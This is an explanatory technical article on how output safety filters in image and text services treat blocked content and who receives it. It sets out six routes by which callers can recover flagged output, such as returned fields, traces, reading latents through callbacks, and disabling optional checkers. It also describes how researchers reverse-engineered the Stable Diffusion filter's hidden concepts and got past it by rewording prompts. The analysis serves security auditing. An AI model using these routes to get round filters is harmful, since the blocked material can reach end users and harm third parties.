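# When a safety filter hides flagged AI output from users but returns it to developers

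## How an output filter works and who receives what it blocks

An output filter is software that checks a generative AI model's output before an application shows it to anyone. If the text or image breaks a policy, such as one on nudity, violence or personal data, the user sees a black image, a stock sentence or a row of placeholders instead. Systems differ a good deal in what they do with the original, and the user usually cannot tell what happened to it.

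Safe Stable Diffusion is a ready-made program for turning prompts into pictures. It is part of Diffusers, an open-source library that the company Hugging Face publishes. When the program's built-in checker flags a picture, the user of an application built on it sees a black square, but the application also receives the flagged picture. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the program's reference page, lists what the program returns: the images for display, a true-or-false flag for each, the safety concept in force, and a field named `unsafe_images` that holds the flagged pictures. The flagged picture stays off the screen only because the application shows the images for display instead of those in `unsafe_images`. Hugging Face no longer tests or updates this program, though developers can still run it.

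### The four parties

The provider runs the model or publishes the library, and supplies the filter. The developer is the person or firm that builds an application using that model or library. The caller is the program that sends the request and receives the full response, together with whoever controls that program. The developer usually controls it, but a thief who has stolen the developer's access key is also a caller and gets the same response. The end user sees only what the developer's application displays.

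In a hosted service, the model and the filter both run on the provider's machines, so the caller gets only what the provider puts into the response. For example, when the filter on Google's Gemini models blocks an answer, it clears the field that would have held the text, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The sample response there contains a reason code, `SAFETY`, and probability and severity scores for each of four kinds of harm (0.95 and 0.43 for dangerous content), but no text. The end user then sees whatever the developer has prepared. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to write their own message for the equivalent event on Claude models.

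When a library runs on the developer's own machine, no response crosses a network and the provider receives nothing. The provider wrote the code, but the model, the filter and the finished picture are all in the memory of a computer that the developer controls. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces the code of the original checker for the image model Stable Diffusion. The checker overwrites each flagged image with zeros, which makes it black, and returns the altered images with a list of flags. That version has no extra field for the originals. The provider can only choose what the library's functions return, and the original picture was still on the developer's computer until the checker overwrote it.

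### One request in five steps

A filtered request goes through generation, detection, decision, delivery and recording. *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives an example that shows all five steps. AWS's hosted service, Bedrock, lets developers attach a configured set of filters, which AWS calls a "guardrail", to a model. In the example, the developer forbids the topic of heavy metal music, then tests the filter on the model's answers by asking for a list of all genres of rock. The request is harmless, but the answer will probably mention heavy metal.

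Bedrock checks the request first and finds nothing wrong, so the model generates its list. The forbidden text now exists, even if the guardrail then blocks it. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, customers still pay for the model's work when the guardrail blocks the answer, but they pay no model charge when it blocks the request.

The detector then judges whether the output breaks a policy and returns a verdict. In the heavy metal example, the verdict identifies the forbidden topic. Other verdicts are a simple yes or no, or a grade. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, sorts text into four categories of harm at four levels of severity. Google's two scores separately measure how likely a passage is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, so a passage can score low on the first and high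 on the second.

The Stable Diffusion checker that Boykis describes converts the picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and measures how closely its direction matches that of each of 17 stored vectors, one per sensitive concept. It subtracts each concept's threshold from the similarity score and flags the picture if any result is positive. A match with a separate group of "special care" concepts adds 0.01 to the later scores, which makes the test slightly stricter. The checker makes mistakes. For example, Boykis got a black square for a prompt about dolphins. "Flagged" therefore means only that the detector judged the output to break a policy.

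A detector can also check only what the system passes to it. On the Bedrock interface in this example, the guardrail does not evaluate the arguments a model writes when it calls an outside tool, such as a search function or a database.

The decision turns the verdict into an action, usually using a threshold. If a developer sets Google's filter to block only high scores, output with a medium score gets through, though a stricter setting would block it. Systems also need a rule for when there is no verdict. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the developer has to check the response for an error message to find out.

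The delivery step determines which content goes to whom. In the AWS example, the main output field contains the sentence that the developer wrote in advance, "Sorry, the model generated an answer that mentioned heavy metal music," and a status field shows that the guardrail intervened. If the developer has asked for one, the same response can also include a trace, which is a diagnostic record of what the filter found and did. The decision to block applies to the main field and does not by itself determine what other channels, such as the trace, contain.

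Finally, both the developer and the provider can record blocked content. AWS's *Create your guardrail* notes that blocked content appears as plain text in the developer's invocation logs, which store requests and answers, if the developer has enabled them. Microsoft states that it does not store prompts or answers for content filtering, but its separate abuse monitoring process allows authorised employees to assess flagged prompts and answers and correct the classification. People at the provider, the developer or both may therefore read an answer that the end user never saw.

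### Filtering the request or the output

Many services filter both requests and outputs. A request filter acts before the service sends the model's answer anywhere, so it withholds only the prompt, which the caller already has. An output filter withholds new text that the model has generated. The caller can tell from the response which filter acted. Azure returns an error for a forbidden prompt, but for a forbidden answer it returns a formally successful response that lists the content filter as the reason it ended. According to Google, Gemini responds to a blocked prompt with feedback about the prompt and no candidate answer, and to a blocked answer with a candidate whose content is missing.

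How many cases each filter handles depends on the thresholds. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested Jev, a detector that scores text for harmfulness. In its tiered set-up, Jev blocks requests scoring 0.90 or more and passes those scoring below 0.30 to the model with no check on the answer. For requests in between, the model answers, and Jev scores the answer without seeing the prompt and blocks it at 0.50 or above. With no filter in place, the model answered 774 of the study's prompts. By their scores, 481 of these would have been blocked at the request and 214 would have been answered with no check. The output filter would have checked the answers to the remaining 79, about a tenth.

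### Blocking, masking and labelling

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions developers can choose. Blocking replaces the whole answer with a stock message. Masking, which Bedrock offers only for sensitive information, replaces the flagged details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL} and leaves the answer usable. The third action, which AWS calls detect mode, leaves the answer unchanged and reports what was detected. AWS's sample result for this mode shows violence detected with low confidence and the action listed as "NONE". AWS recommends detect mode for testing a guardrail before it affects customers.

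Microsoft also distinguishes detecting content from filtering it. Its *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes several detectors that return separate `detected` and `filtered` values, and the first can be true while the second is false. A developer who reads only `detected` might believe that the service had removed something when the response still contains the full text. Google offers a setting that returns scores without blocking, and another, `OFF`, that neither blocks nor returns scores. `OFF` is the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards.

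Some filters return a corrected answer instead. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a filter called Guard, a proxy that handles every request and answer passing between user and model. If an answer fails a check, Guard can request a corrected version from the model, check that too, and return only the correction, so the rejected draft does not get past Guard by this route.

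### Why an accurate filter can withhold nothing

A filter here means a detector together with the delivery rule that acts on its verdict. Discussions of filter quality tend to focus on the detector. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines detector quality formally. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is a function *F* that takes a prompt *u* and an output *w* and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. The guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact, or perfect, if it does both.

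This definition does not specify where *w* goes once *F* has returned 1. Suppose the delivery rule gives the end user a black square, and gives the caller the same square plus *w* in another field. Even if *F* is exact, the caller still receives every picture the model makes. A better detector changes only which field a picture arrives in. If anything, it makes the second field more useful to someone who wants forbidden pictures, since an exact detector would put all of those pictures there and no others. Strict delivery, which returns no blocked content, withholds too much when the detector is poor. If a strict service had blocked the dolphins, the developer could not have looked at the picture to find out what went wrong.

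A claim about a filter's strength is therefore incomplete unless it names the party the filter is meant to stop. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, accounts for this in its ratings. It rates output filtering as ready for use against a hostile user, provided that the deployer (called the developer here) cooperates.

### Six routes to the caller

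Flagged output is recoverable if the end user cannot see it but the caller can obtain it through the system's documented interface. Breaking into the provider's servers or tricking the detector into a wrong verdict does not count. The designs examined in the following sections make flagged output recoverable by six routes.

| Route | How it works |
|---|---|
| Optional or late check | The developer can leave the check out, or the caller can obtain the content before the check runs. |
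| Returned field | The response holds the original in a second field beside its replacement. |
| Trace or log | A diagnostic record or stored log quotes the content that the filter removed. |
| Early stream | The service sends the output piece by piece before the verdict is in. |
| Encrypted block | The caller receives the content in a form that it can store and send back but is not meant to read. |
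| Revealing verdict | A category, score or position in the text discloses something about the missing content. |

The first four can give the caller the original output. On Bedrock, for instance, AWS warns that the trace contains the model's unmasked answer. An encrypted block discloses less, because the caller holds it but can't read it. OpenAI offers one for its models' reasoning, the working that precedes an answer. Callers can use it to continue a conversation that OpenAI does not store, according to a passage of its reference documentation quoted in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, a thread on the company's developer forum. A verdict discloses the least, though the amount depends on its detail. A bare "yes" shows only that the detector flagged the output, while Google's sample response also identifies the kind of harm and gives it a score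 to several decimal places.

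## Whom the filter protects, and why developers are trusted with flagged output

Whether returning flagged output to the caller is a defect depends on whom the provider wants the filter to stop. A threat model describes who might cause harm and what each of them can access. For output filters, it has four main cases: an end user who comes across disturbing output by accident, a malicious end user of an honest developer's application, a careless developer, and a malicious caller.

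### The four cases

Image models sometimes produce nudity or violence that nobody asked for. Hugging Face says Safe Stable Diffusion was created to address this problem, which arises because the original model was trained on unfiltered images from the web. Its designers found that the prompt "Japanese body" mostly produced explicit nudity in the original model, while "U.S. American body" produced ordinary pictures. Someone who types "Japanese body" for a school project doesn't want to see nudity and can't access the developer's program. Unless the detector misses the image, a filter that returns the original to the developer's program still protects this user, because the application shows a black square instead.

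A malicious end user will keep rewording prompts to get a forbidden picture. If the developer is honest and the application keeps the original on the developer's server, this user sees the same black square as everyone else. Rewording may eventually produce a picture that the detector wrongly passes, but a stricter delivery rule would not prevent that, so the filter's strength in this case depends on the detector's accuracy.

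A flagged picture still reaches the user's computer if the application sends the provider's whole response to the browser and relies on code in the page to hide the picture. An application that runs the model on the user's machine has the same problem, because the end user is also the caller.

A careless developer means no harm but may never have read the reference page. They might save whole responses to a log, display the wrong field or forward everything to the browser. A filter that returns the flagged output protects end users only until the developer makes one of these mistakes. The original Stable Diffusion checker is safer in this respect because it replaces flagged images with black ones, so a developer who mishandles its result can't expose the flagged images.

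Careless developers can also switch the filter off. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a thread on the forum of fast.ai, a machine-learning course, a learner describes training an image model on photographs of a toy cat. When the learner changed the test prompt from the toy riding a bicycle to the toy flying a plane, the checker wrongly flagged one of the pictures. The learner could not tell why and disabled the checker. Had the program returned the flagged picture along with the black square, the learner could have seen that it was harmless and might have left the checker on. Returning the original can therefore make a careless developer's application either safer or less safe, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

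A filter that returns the original output to the caller gives no protection against a malicious caller, who can keep, publish or sell the flagged output. This caller may be a developer who opened an account for that purpose or someone who stole an honest developer's key.

### What library authors tell developers

Hugging Face states a threat model of this kind in a message that its Diffusers library prints when a developer loads Stable Diffusion without the safety checker. In it, Hugging Face and the Diffusers team tell developers to follow the model's licence and not to show unfiltered results in services open to the public. They "strongly recommend to keep the safety filter enabled in all public facing circumstances", with an exception for "analyzing network behavior or auditing its results", which means studying the model or checking its output.

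So Hugging Face wants to protect the public, and it treats developers as people who may have good reason to look at everything. The warning might make a careless developer think again, but it can't stop a malicious one, because it is only a line in the developer's own log and the program keeps running. The design of Safe Stable Diffusion places even more trust in developers. When its checker flags a picture while safety guidance is on, the developer gets a message with the original's location and permission to view it "at your own discretion".

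A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, another fast.ai thread, states the same rule less formally. It announced that Diffusers 0.5.1 had a simpler way to disable the filter, but said this was only for experimentation and research. The writer asked readers not to use it in "production services, demos or anything facing the public", and added that doing so might breach the licence they had accepted. Replicate, a company that hosts image models, also treats the public and developers differently. According to its *Safety checking*, the checker is on for people who use certain models through the company's website, but developers can disable it through the programming interface.

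Diffusers warns developers who run a model without a checker only if the model's configuration says that it requires one, and the model's publisher controls that setting. For Stable Diffusion 2, patrickvonplaten (2022), in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, changed the published files so that the warning would not appear. Stability AI had removed much of the sexual material from that model's training data, but the designers of Safe Stable Diffusion still measured a 40% chance of an inappropriate picture on prompts that they had collected for their links to such content, against 39% for version 1.4. Their classifiers were rather strict, which inflates both figures. Still, the absence of a warning does not mean that a model's pictures need no checking.

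### When the caller is not the developer

A provider that returns flagged output to a developer also returns it to anyone who has the developer's access key. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the use of stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company alleges that the defendants obtained and traded legitimate customers' keys and other login details, and used the service to generate thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

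Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* adds that members of the group collected login details that customers had left publicly exposed, and resold the access. Microsoft divides the group into people who built the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them to make images. These are a plaintiff's allegations. If they are true, the people sending requests were neither the developers who had signed up for the service nor the end users of those developers' applications, and they could have gained access even if Microsoft had vetted every customer carefully.

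The trade in stolen access has since grown. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the theft of access to language models, which it calls "LLMJacking". Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that the thieves bypass a company's chatbot and reach the model behind it, usually with a stolen key or login token. This removes the part of the system that a hide-from-the-screen filter depends on, because the chatbot would have displayed a stock message and hidden the rest of the response.

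*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some organisations had never activated a language-model service until attackers did so on their accounts. In one case, the attackers made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. Another operation sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month and ran up almost $1 million in costs for its victim.

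Both accounts are mainly about money, and most buyers of cheap access probably want ordinary model output. But a provider can't assume that the caller is a developer who accepted its terms. According to Sugue, Google's advice includes spending caps and keys that work only for particular models and uses. These measures limit how much a thief can do with a key, but they don't change what each response contains.

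### Client-side enforcement

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists a closely related mistake. Entry 602, "client-side enforcement of server-side security", covers a server that relies on its client, the program that sends it requests, to carry out a check that protects the server. Whoever controls the client can change it to remove the check.

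MITRE's *CWE-602* gives the example of a server that accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change a customer's address. The official client always logs in first, so the server doesn't check that whoever sends the second command has logged in. An attacker can write a client that skips the login and changes the address.

MITRE recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client performs. The client's checks are still useful because they quickly tell honest users that their input is invalid. They also help reveal attacks, since an attack may be under way if the server receives input that the official client would have rejected. MITRE also advises designers to manage trust in one central place when a product has many communication channels, because a programmer may otherwise forget the check on one of them. An AI service that sends responses through a main field,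 a trace, a log and a stream has this problem.

In a hosted AI service, the provider runs the server and the developer's application is the client. If the provider returns flagged output and relies on the application to hide it, the hiding happens on the client. Whether this is an instance of CWE-602 depends on the filter's purpose. If the filter is meant only to spare end users an unpleasant surprise, the application is a sensible place to hide the output, and hiding it there does not harm the server. If the provider also wants to prevent callers from using its model to make forbidden material, it is relying on those same callers to enforce the restriction. Even then, CWE-602 is a slightly loose fit, because MITRE's definition concerns protecting the server, and the people harmed by a forged document or an intimate image are usually third parties.

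When a library runs on the developer's machine, there is no provider's server to protect, so the weakness does not arise between Hugging Face and the developer. It can still arise between the developer and the end user. For example, if a web application sends both versions of a picture to the browser and hides one of them there, the end user controls the filter.

### Why developers want to see flagged output

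The strongest argument for trusting developers is that much of what filters flag is harmless. The designers of Safe Stable Diffusion needed a detector to measure how well their method worked, and they rejected Stable Diffusion's built-in checker because it flagged too many harmless pictures (false positives). They still considered it suitable for warning users and hiding doubtful pictures. They made this judgement in 2022–23 and gave no figure for the checker's errors.

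*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) gives a newer comparison, in which two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker agreed with their labels on 59.0% of the images, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted detector, on 89.2%. Agreement rates mix false alarms with misses, so we can't tell from the 59% how many harmless pictures the checker flagged. But the comparison shows that a developer who relies on the checker that came with the model may be using a much worse detector than they could get elsewhere.

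For current text filters, the rate of false alarms varies a great deal with the material:

| Study | Detector | Harmless material | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HE-Guardrail* (2026) | Llama Guard | 1,805 prompts, over half of them chosen to provoke needless refusals | 1.83% |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) | Llama Guard | Clinical questions | 6.4% |
| The same | ShieldGemma | Clinical questions | 1.3% |
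| Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE* | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Model answers | 14.76% |

Meta makes the Llama Guard family of detectors, and Google makes ShieldGemma. The two Llama Guard figures and the ShieldGemma figure come from tests on prompts, so they are only a rough guide to how these detectors would treat output. In the medical test, both detectors also blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions.

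Wu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on answers from four models, two of which had been edited to suppress refusals. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance of errors, and it still missed 10.60% of the unsafe answers. The material was difficult because 57% of the prompts were unsafe and many of those were disguised, so even a safe answer often dealt with a dangerous subject. ShieldGemma, which rarely flagged harmless clinical questions, was among the detectors that flagged safe content in this test far more often than they missed unsafe content. A developer therefore can't assume that a published false-alarm rate will hold for their own application, and has to look at what the filter flags there.

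Even a low false-alarm rate can fill a log with harmless text, because most output is harmless. If *b* is the share of outputs that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the harmless share of flagged output is *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*). Suppose that one output in a hundred is harmful and the detector has YuFeng-XGuard-8B's error rates. Out of 10,000 outputs, it would catch 89 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,460 others, so 94% of the flagged output would be harmless. With a false-alarm rate of 1.83% and the same catch rate, the share would still be about two-thirds. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption, and in an application that attracts more abuse, false alarms would make up a smaller share of flagged output.

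Artists have particular reason to complain about nudity filters. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity detectors on artworks and counted any artistic nude they flagged as an error. The detectors flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of a set of previously censored contemporary works, and between 7.44% and 35.8% of nudes from the online collection WikiArt. The detector with the fewest false alarms was more permissive towards nudity in general, but no better at telling art from pornography. These figures are two years old, and someone who thinks a platform should hide all nudity would not call the flags errors. But a developer who builds a tool for life-drawing classes has good reason to want the flagged pictures back.

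Developers also need examples to choose and adjust a detector. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four detectors on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them, or about 96,000, while LlamaGuard-3 flagged 12.76%, or just over a million. A developer can't determine from those percentages alone which detector is closer to their own policy. They would have to look at images on which the detectors disagree, all of which have been flagged by at least one detector.

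Auditing a filter is even harder when its makers explain little about it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues complained that the filter was obfuscated and poorly documented, which made it hard for users to understand its limits or improve it. They worked out from the code that it targets sexual content and ignores violence. A developer who had assumed otherwise might have shown violent pictures to children. Flagged output would not have revealed this gap, because the filter passed the violent pictures. Auditors therefore need to see passed output to find what a filter misses, as well as flagged output to find false alarms.

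Some developers can build a better detector than the one they were given. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, tested five dedicated image detectors on pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. The detectors flagged between 0% and 5.5% of 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds, but caught only 1.6% to 44% of 500 harmful ones. The low false-alarm rates are less impressive given how many harmful pictures the detectors missed, and a detector with no false alarms in 200 pictures could still have a false-alarm rate of around 1.5%.

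The researchers then tried their own detector, which prompts a general-purpose model to check specific conditions for each of five harmful uses. With GPT-5.4 as the model, it caught 90.8% of the harmful pictures and flagged none of the harmless ones. The same model caught 62.6% when prompted for a single judgement under a general safety policy. A developer could add such a detector after any provider's filter to catch what that filter misses, but would need the flagged originals to overrule the provider's false alarms as well. Such research also depends on harmful examples. Zhu and colleagues needed 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful.

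These are good reasons to let developers see flagged output, and withholding all of it makes their work harder. But most of these reasons only call for particular people to look at samples. A developer can adjust a threshold or audit a filter without every flagged picture going to the program that serves the public, and keeping some kinds of flagged material carries legal risk. The exception is an application that has to overrule false alarms as they happen, because it needs the original immediately.

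### Could callers remove the filter anyway?

Another defence of returning the original is that anyone who runs a model on their own machine could remove the filter anyway. This is true for a skilled caller using a local library, because they control the computer that makes the picture and Diffusers has a supported option for running without the checker. If Hugging Face deleted the `unsafe_images` field, such a caller would lose only a little convenience.

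The argument is weaker for everyone else. To remove a filter, a developer has to decide to do it, look for the option and, with many models, see the warning, whereas an extra field arrives without any decision. A developer who would never switch the checker off can still write flagged pictures to disk by saving the program's whole result. Someone with no programming skill may also be using an application that another person packaged, and can access only what that application exposes. Hugging Face recommends that developers keep the checker on and warns those who don't, which would make little sense if defaults didn't influence people.

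How much defaults influence people is uncertain. The learner with the toy cat disabled the checker after one puzzling result, which suggests that even beginners can easily get past it. But that learner acted deliberately, in a private experiment, and a default has more effect on developers who never think about the filter.

The argument fails for hosted models because the caller can't edit a filter that runs on the provider's machines. If the provider includes flagged output in the response, even an expert gets output they couldn't otherwise have gotten from that service.

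A provider might also argue that the caller could make the same material with an open model, but whether that is true depends on the material. Plenty of models can produce a nude, so withholding one from a determined caller may achieve little. The argument is less convincing for output that only the hosted model is capable enough to produce. Companies can also put a local library behind a hosted service. A company that runs Safe Stable Diffusion on its own servers and forwards the full result gives its customers the flagged pictures, although those customers could not have removed the checker.

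## Image checks that are optional or come too late

Stable Diffusion's developers released the model publicly in August 2022 with the checker described earlier, which blacks out any picture it flags. Developers who use Hugging Face's Diffusers library can remove or replace this checker, which runs only once the picture is complete. They can therefore obtain pictures that the checker would have flagged without having to fool it.

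### How the checker scores a picture

The checker first passes the picture through CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in this version) that represents its content. A photograph of a horse and the words "a horse" should have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the checker's makers defined 17 sensitive concepts by storing the embedding of a word or short phrase for each.

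The checker compares the picture's embedding *e* with a concept's embedding *c* by cosine similarity:

cos(*e*, *c*) = (*e* · *c*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, and dividing by it means only their directions matter. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

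Each concept *i* has its own threshold *t*ᵢ, and its score is:

*s*ᵢ = cos(*e*, *c*ᵢ) − *t*ᵢ + *a*

The checker flags the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero. The code that Boykis reproduces rounds each score to three decimal places, so a picture that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 still passes.

The adjustment *a* is the 0.01 that the checker adds after a match with a "special care" concept, and is otherwise 0. Rando and colleagues found that there are three of these concepts and that all of them describe children, so the checker is slightly stricter with pictures that seem to show a child. (The pseudocode in their appendix has this adjustment the wrong way round, but their main text agrees with the code.)

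The thresholds for the 17 concepts range from 0.18 to 0.22. They are low because CLIP's vectors for a picture and a text rarely point in nearly the same direction, even when the two match.

This invented example uses embeddings of three numbers instead of 768. Suppose a picture's embedding is (2, 6, 9), which has length 11, and a concept's embedding is (1, 0, 0), which has length 1. The concept's threshold is 0.19. The cosine similarity is 2/11, or about 0.182, and subtracting the threshold gives a score of about −0.008, so this concept does not flag the picture. If the picture also matches a special care concept, the score rises to about 0.002 and the checker flags it.

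The checker blocks an image if any of its 17 scores is positive. An image can score highly for reasons unrelated to nudity. When Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, the checker blocked 8 of 15, but it blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

### What the hidden concepts covered

Anyone could read the checker's code and its stored embeddings, but not the words that produced them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through the same CLIP model and looking for embeddings identical to the stored ones. People recover weak passwords from their scrambled forms in much the same way. A pass through the list took about a minute on a graphics card that cost less than a dollar to rent.

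The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and made close guesses at the other two. After publishing, they learned that LAION, the group that assembled the model's training images, already had a plain list of the concepts in a public repository. No documentation connected that list to the checker. The list confirmed their results and corrected the two guesses, including an important change from "naked person" to "naked child".

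All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, so the checker doesn't flag violence. It also passed distressing pictures of starvation and injury. The special care concepts didn't help with violent pictures of children, because they only make the 17 sexual concepts easier to trigger. The researchers also found that simple rewording could get some sexual pictures past the filter.

The makers gave two reasons for hiding the words. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. According to a copy of the model's description on Hugging Face, they also wanted to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The researchers accepted that the first reason had some merit, though putting the list behind a content warning would probably have addressed that concern. Their work undermined the second reason within about two months of the model's release.

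Rando and colleagues still thought secrecy did more harm than good. It left developers unable to tell which extra detectors an application needed, and someone could use a hidden list for censorship unnoticed. When a developer asked on the project's public issue tracker about the concepts, the team did not point to the LAION list. Rando and colleagues recommended that providers document their filters openly, keep a public record of known failures and name a contact for reporting new ones.

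Publishing the list of words could help people avoid the filter, but hiding it protects very little, because anyone who runs this checker locally can already test as many pictures as they like. Secrecy may help more on a hosted service, where a caller can test the filter only by sending requests that the provider can count and limit.

The team also added the checker late, putting it into Stability AI's earlier release for researchers only three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues argued that removing sensitive material from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. It would also keep people from recovering hidden pictures, since the model couldn't make them. But removing such material thoroughly is hard, as the results for Stable Diffusion 2 showed.

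### A part that developers can remove or replace

Diffusers builds an image generator, which it calls a pipeline, from separate parts. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the reference page for the ordinary Stable Diffusion pipeline, lists the checker among these parts, alongside the text encoder and the network that makes the picture. The source code for the Safe Stable Diffusion pipeline marks the checker as optional.

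That code does guard against an incomplete setup. The checker needs a helper component to convert pictures into the form that CLIP accepts. If a developer loads the checker without the helper, the program stops with an error instead of silently skipping the check. If the developer leaves out the checker altogether, the program prints the warning described earlier and continues.

Because the checker is a separate part that judges only the finished picture, a developer can attach it to a model that came without one. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user wanted to do this for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Another participant reported that the checker worked with a customised model, and one reply suggested that it was not tied to a particular version of Stable Diffusion. A developer can also replace the checker with a detector that covers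 violence.

A replacement can also change what happens to flagged pictures. The standard code, in Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py*, blacks them out before returning them with the verdicts. A public demo on Hugging Face contains an edited version that has the same scoring rule and is equally accurate, but it returns only the verdicts and leaves the pictures unchanged. Another part of the demo's program then has to decide what to show.

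Libraries also differ in whether they include a checker by default. Diffusers loads a checker if the model was published with one. Bumblebee, a library for the Elixir programming language, uses a checker only if the developer specifies one. Its results contain an image and, optionally, an `is_safe` field.

When a check is optional, an image can be flagged, not flagged, or not checked at all. In Diffusers, the verdict field is empty if no check took place. One user's output in the forum thread contains a picture and `None` in place of a verdict. A developer who treats an empty verdict as a clean one will show unchecked pictures as if they had passed.

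### The picture exists before the check

Even with the checker in place, the caller can obtain the picture before the check runs. Stable Diffusion does most of its computation on a latent, a compressed version of the picture. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, while its latent has 16,384, so working on the latent saves a great deal of computing. A decoder turns the latent into a full-size picture at the end.

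MindSpore, a machine-learning framework from Huawei, has its own version of Diffusers, and the source code shows the order of operations:

1. The program encodes the prompt and fills a latent with random noise.
2. At each step, of which there are 50 by default, a network estimates the noise in the latent and the program removes some of it.
3. At the end of each step, the program passes the latent to the developer's callback, if there is one.
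4. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into a picture.
5. The checker examines the picture and blacks it out if it matches a sensitive concept.
6. The program converts the picture to the requested format and returns it with the verdict.

A callback is a function that the developer writes and the pipeline runs at a set point. Hugging Face's *Pipeline callbacks*, part of the documentation for Diffusers 0.38.0, suggests using callbacks to stop generating an image early if the developer doesn't like how it is turning out, or to switch off a compute-heavy part of the process once it has had most of its effect. Developers can also use them to monitor progress, and one example converts the latent into an ordinary image file at every step.

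That example uses a later model, Stable Diffusion XL, but the ordinary Stable Diffusion pipeline also passes the latent to callbacks by default. Early versions of Diffusers did this too, through an older form of callback. The feature is supported, and many developers have good reason to use it.

In the early steps, the latent is mostly noise, so a picture made from it would reveal little. After the final step, however, the callback receives the latent that is about to go to the decoder. This latent contains the whole picture in compressed form, and the checker has not yet run. If the checker then flags the picture, it blacks out only the decoded copy and leaves whatever the callback saved unchanged.

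A developer can also ask the pipeline for the latent as its final output. The program then skips both the decoder and the checker, and leaves the verdict field empty. This is useful for passing the latent to a second model that adds detail, because decoding and re-encoding it would waste time and lose some quality. The checker couldn't examine the latent anyway, since CLIP is built to take ordinary pictures. The program that later decodes the latent has to check the picture, and if its developer assumes the first program already did, neither program checks it.

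On the developer's own machine, a malicious caller gains little from these routes, because they could simply remove the checker. Careless developers are the bigger concern. Suppose a drawing application uses a callback to show users a live preview. Someone types an innocent prompt, the model happens to produce nudity, and the user watches the picture form for several seconds before the checker flags it and a black square replaces it.

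The developer could run the checker on every preview before displaying it, but decoding a picture each time slows the program, and the checker's thresholds may not suit half-finished pictures. A progress bar takes less computation and avoids the problem because it shows no pictures. A developer who wants previews could show only very coarse ones, or check a few and display nothing in between.

### Hosted services that make the check a setting

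On a hosted service, the caller can't read a latent from the provider's memory and can use callbacks only if the provider offers them. The caller's access to unchecked images therefore depends on which settings the provider exposes and what it returns when it flags something.

Replicate keeps its checker on for the website but lets developers disable it through the programming interface (API). On the website, it stays on for the base versions of Stable Diffusion XL and Flux (a family of image models from the German company Black Forest Labs), and for any model adapted from them. Replicate says that the checker can be too restrictive and sometimes flags safe pictures, and that developers may prefer to use their own detector or another company's.

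Those are reasonable grounds, and the website rule should protect a casual visitor from unpleasant surprises. It does little to stop a determined visitor, who could use the API instead. Replicate also relies on developers who disable the checker to replace it. The documentation presents this as an opportunity for developers and describes no test of whether they have done so.

Black Forest Labs keeps more control over its own service. The caller receives the status "Request Moderated" if the service flags the prompt or an input image, and "Content Moderated" if it flags the finished picture. In both cases the result field is empty (`null`), so the caller does not receive the flagged picture, even in blurred form.

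Callers can adjust the strictness of this moderation with the `safety_tolerance` setting, which covers both input and output. Cloudflare, which offers the company's FLUX.2 [max] model through its platform, documents a scale from 0 (strictest) to 5 (most permissive), with a default of 2. Cloudflare describes none of the values as "off", so the provider decides how far callers can loosen the filter.

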